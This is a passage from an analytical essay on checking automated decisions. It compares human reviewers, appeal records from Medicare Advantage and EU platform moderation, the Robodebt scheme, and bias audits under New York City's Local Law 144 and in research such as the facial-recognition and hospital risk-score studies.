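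Green's case for testing is stronger than his general pessimism about reviewers. He acknowledges that hotline staff in Allegheny County overrode many errors, and many of the studies he relies on tested people who had little independent information. Those studies do not show that a caseworker with a full file and a telephone is equally unable to catch errors. But an agency cannot know in advance whether its reviewers will behave like the hotline staff or like the recruiters, which supports his case for testing.

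Laboratory tests may not settle the question either, because people who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than a caseworker reading the fortieth file of the day. Green's plan for continued monitoring matters because an agency could pass the initial test and still have reviewers who catch very little a year later. Public approval makes leaders answer for choosing a system, but a council has no special ability to tell whether reviewers will find the system's mistakes.

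### Whether better conditions would help

One reply to Green is that reviewers fail because organisations give them a job they cannot do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is more hopeful than Green. It defines effective oversight as involvement that has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the conditions for effective oversight include the power to override the system, freedom from fear of repercussions, and access to the information needed to evaluate the system's decisions.

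These conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Authority alone isn't enough. The recruiters and bankers were completely free to override the system and did so constantly, but their results did not improve. The hotline staff sometimes needed a supervisor's permission, yet they were better at spotting errors. Reviewers need authority to correct a system's errors, but having it does not help them decide when to use it.

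Access to independent information looks more promising. It is the clearest difference between the hotline and the two experiments, and it should help because reviewers can catch an error only if they have information that conflicts with the output. The comparison is far from conclusive, because the hotline staff also differed in training, experience and the kind of error they faced. A better test would randomly give some reviewers only the system's file and others the same file plus a call to the applicant.

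Time probably matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people rely more on automated advice when tasks are complex or time is short. But more time with an uninformative file may just make reviewers more confident in their guesses. The students' main problem was that they adjusted the wrong estimates, and nothing in the experiment suggests that more time would have changed this.

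Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch errors. The recruiters could see how each characteristic had affected the grade, but the generic system still influenced them. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. In the evidence he reviews, training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it. He is more positive about asking reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the system's. This can improve the result, perhaps because reviewers have to consider the case before they have an answer to agree with.

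DWP hides the risk rating from its employees for a similar reason, but hiding it does not show whether the employees' decisions are right. An organisation could measure this directly by taking cases where it knows the right answer, changing some of the system's outputs to wrong ones, and mixing these cases into the reviewers' ordinary work. Suppose a benefit office plants 200 wrongful refusals in this way and its reviewers catch 80. The estimated catch rate is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 33 to 47 per cent. The office would also need to include cases where it knows the system is right, because otherwise reviewers could get a perfect score by overturning everything.

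The planted errors would have to resemble real ones. Leaving an old job in the employment record would test reviewers' actual work more closely than changing a claimant's age to 150, which anyone paying attention would notice. The test would leave out any type of error the office had not thought to plant, and the office would have to make sure that no real claimant lost money because of the test. The fault in Allegheny County was an accidental version of this experiment, and it was informative because nobody had designed the errors to be easy to find.

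Reviewers might be more careful if they know that some cases are tests, but this benefit could fade once the tests stop. An organisation that ran them only for a month before launch could therefore report a higher error-detection rate than its reviewers achieve afterwards. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* likewise argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of human control, and warns that without it, oversight could even make matters worse for the people affected.

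So better-designed oversight might well work, especially if reviewers can get information that the system doesn't have. But meeting every condition on the list shows only that oversight is possible. An organisation still has to find out how many errors its reviewers catch before it can say that oversight protects anyone.

### The missing comparison with appeals and audits

None of these studies compared reviewers with an appeal process or an audit. The recruiters and bankers worked with a fair system, a generic one or none. The students either could adjust the estimate or had to accept it. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared correct scores with incorrect ones, and decisions made before the tool was introduced with those made after. The Michigan comparison was between automated findings and assisted ones, and the meta-analysis compared people, AI and the two together.

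The studies can therefore lower our confidence in human oversight without raising it in the alternatives. If reviewers in the loop often fail to recognise errors, the people who hear appeals may too. Green makes this argument about rules that let someone ask for human review after an automated decision. But his objection is weaker for appeals that accept new facts, because those facts give the reviewer independent information that the recruiters and students lacked.

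The Joint Research Centre's experiment comes close to testing a substantive limit, because the researchers had removed gender and nationality from the fair system's inputs. The gender bias disappeared with that system, while reviewers using the generic system let some of the discrimination through even after a warning. For a bias that came from known inputs, removing those inputs worked better than asking people to correct for it.

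People made the final choice in both groups, so the result shows what happens when an organisation adds a limit to human oversight, but not what the limit would achieve alone. German professionals still favoured Germans when they used the fair system, because a rule about the system's inputs does not bind the person who overrules the system. The fair model was also less accurate in the lending task, where it classified 84.5 per cent of applicants correctly, compared with 91.7 per cent for the generic model.

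## What appeal records show

The experiments on reviewers did not cover appeals, but appeals produce their own records, some covering millions of cases. The largest sets come from American health insurance and European social media. In both, few people appeal, but a large share of appeals succeed. That success rate does not measure how often the original decisions were wrong.

### Refusals of medical care

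Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the American federal health programme mainly for people over 65. Its insurers require prior authorisation for many expensive services, meaning they must approve the treatment before they will cover it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses the figures that insurers have to report to the government.

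Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7 per cent of all requests. Only 11.5 per cent of those refusals were appealed. Insurers hear these appeals themselves, and they reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals they reconsidered, at least in part. These reversals numbered about 380,000, or 9.3 per cent of all refusals. About 3.6 million refusals were not appealed.

Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the data don't show how many refusals it influenced. The high overturn rate is therefore weak evidence against AI. The rate was already above 80 per cent in 2019, so newer tools cannot fully explain it.

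### Removed posts and suspended accounts

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets people complain to a platform for free about its moderation decisions. If that fails, they can go to an independent dispute body. Platforms have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the second half of 2025, they reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of 45.3 million complaints, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a compilation of the platforms' own reports. The rate varied by platform, from 9.6 per cent at YouTube to 93.5 per cent at the online shop SHEIN.

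It is hard to find out how many of these decisions a computer made alone. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared platforms' summary reports with the records they file for individual decisions in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but marked no individual decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, although it often acted almost instantly.

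TikTok's records give the clearest picture of appeals against automated decisions, because the company marked 91 per cent of its decisions in the second half of 2025 as fully automated. It reversed its decision in 46.2 per cent of the 15.4 million complaints it resolved in that period. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed 94.1 per cent of violating uploads without human review in the first half of 2026.

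The rate at which people appeal TikTok's decisions is less certain. TikTok's summary report lists 259 million moderation actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but the company filed individual records for only 169 million. Complaints equal 6 per cent of the first total or 9 per cent of the second. Both rates are approximate because some complaints come from people who wanted TikTok to remove somebody else's post.

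### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls the reversal rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". But the rate covers only the decisions that people appealed, which are not a random sample of all decisions.

Suppose people appeal 10 per cent of refusals and win 80 per cent of the time. If the appeal body is always right, 8 per cent of all refusals are known to have been wrong and 2 per cent are known to have been correct. Nobody has examined the other 90 per cent, so the total share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if all of those were correct, to 98 per cent, if all were wrong.

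More generally, let *t* be the share of refusals that people appeal, *v* the overturn rate and *q* the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. The share of all refusals that were wrong is then

*tv* + (1 − *t*)*q*.

The records give *t* and *v* but not *q*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The overturn rate equals the error rate only if *q* equals *v*. The next table applies the formula to the real records.

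| Record | Automation in the original decisions | Appealed | Overturned | Possible share of decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Some use of AI, amount unknown | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | Unknown | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |
| TikTok in the EU, second half of 2025 | 91% fully automated | 6% or 9% | 46.2% | 3% to 97% |

Both ends of these ranges are extreme. People probably appeal more often when they have a good case, which would make *q* lower than *v*. But doctors and patients also give up on good cases, so *q* is unlikely to be close to zero. Finding *q* requires reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

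Appeal records still give a useful minimum for the number of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that each reversal on the original evidence is a mistake the platform has admitted, so it must have made at least that many. This holds whoever appeals, though the minimum will be far below the true number if only the most confident users complain. The authors work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical.

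Appeal records can show that a platform has missed its accuracy target. For example, a platform might remove a million posts, aim for an error rate of at most 3 per cent, and then reverse 47,000 removals on appeal. It would have conceded errors in 4.7 per cent of its decisions and so missed its target, unless more than 36.2 per cent of the reversals were made for reasons other than a mistake, such as new evidence from the user.

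KFF warns that some original Medicare Advantage requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. If half the reversals depended on new documents, the minimum would fall from 9.3 to 4.6 per cent of refusals. Patients who won with new documents still needed the appeal to get their treatment, so it protected them even if the insurer had decided correctly on the file it had.

TikTok's figures allow a rough version of the same check. The company says that 97.6 per cent of the items its moderation systems flag break its rules, which implies an error rate of 2.4 per cent. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions, equal to 2.8 per cent of the actions in its summary report and 4.2 per cent of those it recorded individually. TikTok therefore appears to have conceded more mistakes than its stated accuracy implies.

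The comparison is not exact, because the complaints may concern earlier decisions, human decisions or posts that TikTok left up. Using the larger total, the contradiction disappears if more than about 13 per cent of the reversals are of these kinds. Agarwal and colleagues advise looking for such mismatches before blaming the moderation. Outsiders can conclude only that TikTok either makes more mistakes than it reports or publishes figures that don't describe the same decisions.

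### Winning because the platform sent nothing

Independent dispute bodies decided against the platform in 85.5 per cent of the 7,770 cases they closed in the second half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* suggests that stronger cases may reach this stage, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions. Another explanation is that platforms often don't send the dispute body the post it is supposed to review.

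Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them, it did not receive the content and decided for the user by default. Users won 88 per cent of cases when these defaults are included, but 59 per cent of those in which the centre could examine the content.

The 59 per cent figure mostly concerns posts that a platform had refused to remove. When a platform had taken down a user's own content, the overturn rate was 52 per cent. For suspended accounts it was 35 per cent, but the centre could review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases. The platforms may have sent material mainly for the suspensions that were easiest to defend, so the lower rate doesn't show that suspensions are more accurate than removals.

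A default win may also change nothing, because the dispute bodies' decisions do not bind the platforms. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 per cent of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13 per cent. An overturn rate that counts wins whether or not the platform acts on them is a poor measure of how many people got their post or account back.

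### Who appeals and who gives up

People can appeal only if they know where to do it. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of them because the dispute fell outside the law's scope. The people who filed those out-of-scope cases were motivated enough to appeal but went to the wrong place. Others presumably never learned that bodies like User Rights existed, although platforms must tell users about them when restricting content.

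Dispute bodies in Europe received only 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 complaints that the platforms had rejected. Most of these bodies charge users nothing, because the platforms pay, so cost is not the main obstacle.

The effort of appealing may explain more. At Appeals Centre Europe, users have to create an account and fill in a form in one of seven languages, and they may already have complained to the platform. The centre received more disputes in March 2026 than in any other month. It attributes this to the involvement of user groups, so organised help seems to make a difference. The platforms' own procedures can also be a barrier. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta does not give users a legally adequate way to challenge moderation decisions.

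An appeal also has to be decided soon enough to help the person who filed it. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide an appeal, which is a long time for someone who earns a living through a suspended account. A patient waiting for chemotherapy may not be able to wait for an insurer to reconsider. Some will pay for the treatment themselves or go without, and they will appear in the records as people who did not appeal.

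Users may also fear the consequences of a weak complaint. The DSA lets platforms stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly file unfounded ones, and YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for this reason in six months. Many were probably deserved, but a user who isn't sure of the rules could reasonably decide not to complain.

The take-up rate also varied among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, which may settle some disagreements before they become appeals. The federal data don't show which patients appealed, so it is unclear whether poorer or sicker people were less likely to do so. If they were, appeals protected them less, but the overall overturn rate would not show this.

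### What a person needs in order to win

Explanations of decisions are of limited help to a rejected person because most don't provide evidence that the decision was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish this evidence from advice on how to get a different result next time, such as by paying off a debt, which the person may also want.

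Suppose a bank lends when it estimates the probability of repayment at more than 80 per cent. It estimates 75 per cent for one applicant and refuses her. The explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her score, which makes little sense. She has good reason to suspect that the model is wrong about some applicants like her, but it could still be right about her.

The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should persuade the bank by its own standards:

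- The bank has a fact wrong. If it recorded her income as €20,000 instead of €30,000, correcting the figure might raise her score to 85 per cent.
- The bank has overlooked a fact that would change the result, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.
- Another model, with equally good support, would have approved her. The refusal then depends on an arbitrary choice between models.

An applicant can often find the first two kinds herself if the bank shows her its data and agrees to consider new facts. Finding the third kind requires building and comparing models, so nearly all applicants would need the bank or a regulator to do it.

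Stewart found that lack of access to evidence was the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 legal disputes he studied. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to use a risk score in sentencing although the defendant could not verify the score. By contrast, a US regulator won a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup after comparing results across applicants and finding that the company's software screened out older people. According to the regulator's complaint, one rejected applicant reapplied with a more recent date of birth, changing nothing else, and was offered an interview.

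In all six of Stewart's cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access to evidence about the algorithm but still lost, because American law shields platforms from liability. The three kinds of evidence are also of little use when an organisation's standards are themselves at fault, because they show only that it misapplied those standards to one person.

### Robodebt

The rule was at fault in Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. The 2023 *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes what happened. From 2015, the government compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with annual income figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, which the tax figures did not show. If the person did not supply better records, the system spread the income evenly over the period and treated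 the difference as a debt.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months of work, then claims benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaged over the year, her income is A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight she was on benefits. Although she owes nothing, she is the one who has to prove it.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow the agency to base welfare debts on averaged income. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income could not establish a debt, and he ruled the same way in later cases. The government did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which might have published a ruling against the method. The tribunal did not publish its first-level welfare decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt were unlikely to hear of them. The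 agency kept using averages for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

Each appellant who won got the right result, and these cases would have counted as successes for the appeal system in an overturn rate. Meanwhile, the same calculation kept producing false debts for people who hadn't appealed.

Defenders of appeals can reply that the courts eventually stopped the scheme. In 2019 Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where a ruling would have been public and hard to ignore. The government stopped relying on averages alone that November, days before it conceded that her debt was invalid. A class action followed, and in 2020 the government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. When the Federal Court approved the settlement, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

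An individual challenge can remove the cause of an error if the ruling is public and the organisation has to follow it. But the government had considerable control over when that happened. Madeleine Masterton's earlier challenge lost its value as a test case when the agency reduced her debt to zero. The Royal Commission recommended publishing significant first-level decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention, which would make it harder for an agency to lose a case and continue the same practice unnoticed.

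Human oversight might not have done better, because a reviewer told to accept averaged income would have approved the false debts. Before the scheme, staff often checked income discrepancies with employers, and a reviewer who still did so would have found many of the false debts.

### Comparing appeals with human oversight

A successful appeal on the original evidence shows that a wrong decision got past every earlier check, including any human reviewer, but not how many other wrong decisions the reviewer had already caught. Appeals by people who were denied also don't reveal wrongful grants, which a reviewer can catch.

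Comparing organisations does not solve the problem. TikTok reversed nearly five times the share of complaints that YouTube did, but the two platforms have different rules, users and appeal standards. A platform can also lower its overturn rate by rejecting more appeals.

Medicare Advantage appeals reversed 9.3 per cent of all refusals, but the share of refusals that were wrong is unknown. The comparison between appeals and human review depends heavily on that share. Assuming every reversal corrected a mistake, appeals corrected 46 per cent of the mistakes if a fifth of all refusals were wrong, but only 12 per cent if four-fifths were. A reviewer who caught 40 per cent of wrongful refusals would do slightly worse than appeals in the first case and more than three times as well in the second.

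An insurer could find out which case applies by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of its refusals, including those nobody appealed. To measure what reviewers add, it would also have to assign requests to them at random, as Michigan's unemployment agency would have needed to do.

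## What audits of automated decisions have achieved

If independent doctors re-examined a sample of an insurer's refusals, this form of audit would find individual mistakes. Audits can also find a pattern across many decisions when no single decision looks wrong.

### What a single file cannot show

Suppose a hiring tool advances 12 per cent of the men it screens and 9 per cent of the women. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 0.75. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer has broken the law.

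A reviewer who reads the rejected applications one by one may find nothing wrong, because the tool rejects most applicants of both sexes and most rejected applicants have some weakness that would explain the result. If the tool had advanced women at the same rate as men, 30 more women would have gone through, but the reviewer cannot tell from the files which 30. The recruiters and bankers who followed a biased system as readily as a fair one faced the same difficulty because they saw only one pair of applicants at a time.

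An audit needs enough cases to distinguish a real pattern from chance. If the tool treated both sexes alike, a gap this large would occur by chance in about 3 per cent of samples with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, but in about half of samples with 100 of each. Even a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance does not prove discrimination, because one group may have more of a skill the job requires, so someone still has to investigate the cause.

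### New York City's Local Law 144

The main field test of compulsory audits is Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023. It covers certain hiring and promotion tools. Each year, an employer that uses one must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The employer must publish a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

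The law sets no minimum audit result, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it.

Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several may need no audit, even if a competitor needs one for the same software. Adding human oversight can take a tool outside the law, which is a poor result if the recruiters don't notice its bias.

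In late 2023, 155 students searched for the audits and notices that the law requires from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because some had no such tool and others had decided that theirs was exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption. One company said it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs, so the law changed some behaviour, though not necessarily by making a tool fairer.

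Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But according to Wright and colleagues, auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. These are the auditors' impressions, not measurements, but they fit the fact that one employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

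*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered 116 audits from 44 reports published by November 2024, and 53 per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This finding and that of the earlier, smaller study can both be right, because an audit reports many ratios. The earlier study had about 30 per report. If each had a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, especially if it concerns a small group.

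Neither study could show whether the law has reduced discrimination. That would require comparable figures from before the law or from similar employers it does not cover, and employers generally did not publish any.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and judged the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

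The department had checked 32 companies and found one compliance problem. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. The department received only two complaints in the two years, but that count is a poor measure of compliance, because candidates often don't know that an employer used a tool, and people who tried to complain may not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls, only three went to the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

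The department testified that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources to make up for this. It now has more resources. In September 2026, it announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). In October, it and two other city agencies warned that companies cannot escape responsibility by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

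It is less clear whether any of this has reached hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. WilmerHale mentions the law in its November 2026 account of the department's work on algorithms but cites no penalty under it. The department's largest recent settlement, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. The new staff could make a real difference, but the law's record so far mostly reflects audits that the city required and rarely checked.

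### Audits that led to repairs

The best-known successes did not depend on a law requiring audits. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. They named the companies and found that all three products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with two more companies added and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

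| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Repeat audit |
|---|---:|---:|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies from the first audit had released more accurate versions by the time of the second. Amazon and Kairos, which were only in the second audit, had higher error rates than any of the three, which suggests that being named contributed to the improvement. The evidence is limited because Amazon and Kairos may also have been improving, and there were no earlier results to compare theirs with. A lower error rate on a set of portraits also does not show that anyone used the software more fairly.

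In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited a risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted how much a patient would cost, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients automatically selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

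The researchers could find the cause of the bias because a hospital had given them the scores along with patients' costs and diagnoses. The company that made the score confirmed the problem on its own data and worked with them on a version that predicted both health and cost. In tests, the new version reduced the bias by 84 per cent. That figure does not measure how many patients later received care because of the new version.

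This audit is also one of the few that allow a comparison with human judgement. For most patients the score was not final, because doctors could consider who should join the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, and estimated that changing what the score predicted would have corrected much more. They studied only one hospital and did not observe the change in use. Still, the bias is a good example of an error that is easier to remove from the system than to catch one patient at a time.

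Publicity, access to data and a willing developer all seem to have helped in these cases. Publicity alone may not be enough. When the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending, its developer disputed the analysis. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) blame such disputes largely on auditors' limited access. They also mention that the group AlgorithmWatch ended an investigation of Instagram under pressure from Instagram's owner, Meta.

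Local Law 144 lacks most of what helped in the earlier cases. Its audits are hard to find, so they attract little publicity. The employer has to commission the audit, but a separate vendor usually builds the tool and would have to fix it.

### Obstacles and the replies to them

Auditors need to know how the tool treated people and which groups those people belonged to. Vendors usually hold the model and its training data, so the employer and its auditor may be unable to examine them. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access and what evidence to collect.

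Many applicants also don't state their race or sex. In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, this information was missing for some applicants. Even a small gap can change the ratio between groups' selection rates substantially. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 out of 120 and the ratio 0.75. If all 20 were women it advanced, the ratio would be 1.08.

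Gerchick and colleagues calculated ranges like this for the published audits. In the worst case for each group, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent if the people with missing information belonged to the groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

Defenders of audits reply that the law could give auditors better access. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models and found that anonymising individual records, or sharing only parts of them, could make the results unreliable. They want access to depend on what the audit needs rather than on what the audited company prefers. They also argue that even simple group comparisons can reveal problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. Both points are reasonable, but better access to a vendor's files would not supply information that applicants never gave. Publishing the range instead of a single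 ratio would at least show how much is unknown.

The measure used in an audit can also miss disparities in who gets selected. For tools that give applicants a score, Local Law 144 compares the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the score the employer requires. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median. The ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. The law also leaves out age and disability. Some auditors used a random-number generator to make up applicants' scores, so their results don't show how the tool treats real people.

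*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes giving auditors fixed criteria, much as accountants have. This would make it harder to choose whichever data or measure looked best, but companies may then work towards the criteria instead of the fairness they are supposed to measure. For example, a vendor could equalise the share of each group scoring above the median and leave the top 100 candidates unchanged. The criteria would therefore need to reflect how each employer uses the tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell software for these audits, discuss weaknesses in the current law's metrics and data requirements as lessons for other places in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

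Auditors may also hesitate to displease the companies that pay them. The rules bar auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The city does not approve auditors, according to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool, but the public cannot tell whether employers kept failures private.

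Private auditing can work better when the company under audit does not choose or pay the auditor. Company-paid audits are usually defended on the grounds that companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but pollution audits provide better evidence. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Hiring tools may be harder to police this way because auditors may disagree about which measure of fairness to use, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney.

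Even an accurate audit changes nothing if nobody has to act on it. Gaikwad and colleagues observe that New York's system secured compliance with procedure but left repairs to other mechanisms. Its defenders expect publication to push employers to buy fairer tools, because candidates can avoid employers with bad results. But candidates can't do this if they can't find the reports. Publishing a low ratio may also expose an employer to a discrimination lawsuit. That threat should encourage employers to fix their tools, but it also encourages them to withhold bad results, because a lawsuit could cost more than the penalty for publishing nothing.

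The threat of lawsuits has become less certain at the federal level. It depends largely on disparate-impact law, which forbids practices that unjustifiably disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally. Burrows (2026), who previously chaired the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking this protection. The attorneys general of 14 states, including New York, write in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that the president cannot repeal the law by executive order. If employers still come to fear lawsuits less, they will have less reason both to hide an unfavorable audit and to fix the tool.

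Instead of relying on lawsuits, a legislature could require an employer whose tool has too low a ratio to fix the tool, justify its results or stop using it. The audit would then be a way to enforce a substantive limit.

### Sending flagged cases to a reviewer

An audit can find a harmful pattern in automated decisions without showing which people were harmed. Human reviewers can correct individual cases but may not know which ones to check, so some proposals use audits to choose the files they read.

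Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, uses a simulation to test a method for checking individual hiring decisions for bias. The method replaces the features in each applicant's record that reveal sex, race or age with those of the favoured group, then scores the applicant again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the method flags the case. An organisation could send flagged cases to a reviewer before the rejection becomes final, which would be human oversight, or collect them for a periodic audit.

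Barach used American census records and a model that predicted high incomes as a stand-in for a hiring tool. Among 14,653 test records, the model rejected about 132 people (0.9 per cent) whom it would have accepted if it had treated them as members of the favoured groups. A reviewer who read the 5 per cent of records whose scores changed most would find 55 per cent of these people, compared with about 6 per cent for a reviewer who read 5 per cent at random.

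The comparison is less informative than it looks because Barach counts people as harmed when the method's own substitution changes their result. By that definition, the method already identifies all 132 people, so an organisation could send only their files to its reviewers. A careful investigator might not consider the same people wrongly rejected.

Targeted review could still greatly reduce the number of files people have to read. If reviewers correct 40 per cent of the wrongful rejections they see, they would correct about 53 of the 132 flagged cases whether they read only those files or all 14,653. But reading every file could also reveal errors, such as an outdated employment record, that the audit would never flag because they are unrelated to sex, race or age. Targeted review is therefore a better substitute for oversight when discrimination is the main concern than when the system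 makes many kinds of mistake.

It also needs the personal information that many New York audits lacked, and it cannot remove all the unfairness. Correcting every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for sex from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. The remaining features, such as education and working hours, also differed between men and women.

The simulation included no human reviewers, so it did not test audit-triggered review against oversight alone. Reviewers might accept flags without much thought or assume that unflagged files are fine. The explanations they receive may not help much. In one example, the model standing in for the hiring tool scored a woman 38.1 points lower than it would have if she had belonged to the favoured groups, but the protected characteristics listed in the explanation accounted for only 21.5 of those points.

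A proper test would give two groups of reviewers the same number of hours and similar cases, with known errors of several kinds mixed in. One group would receive the audit's flags, and the other would review files as usual. Researchers could then compare how many wrongful refusals each group corrected and how many correct decisions it wrongly changed.

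## What happens when an input or a use is forbidden

Reviewers and auditors examine decisions that an organisation is free to make. A substantive limit restricts that freedom by forbidding an input or a use, or by requiring a result.

A forbidden input is a fact that the decision-maker may not use. Race is the most familiar example. Some laws also restrict facts that correlate with race, such as a criminal record. American "ban the box" laws, named after the tick-box on application forms, stop employers from asking about a criminal record until late in the hiring process.

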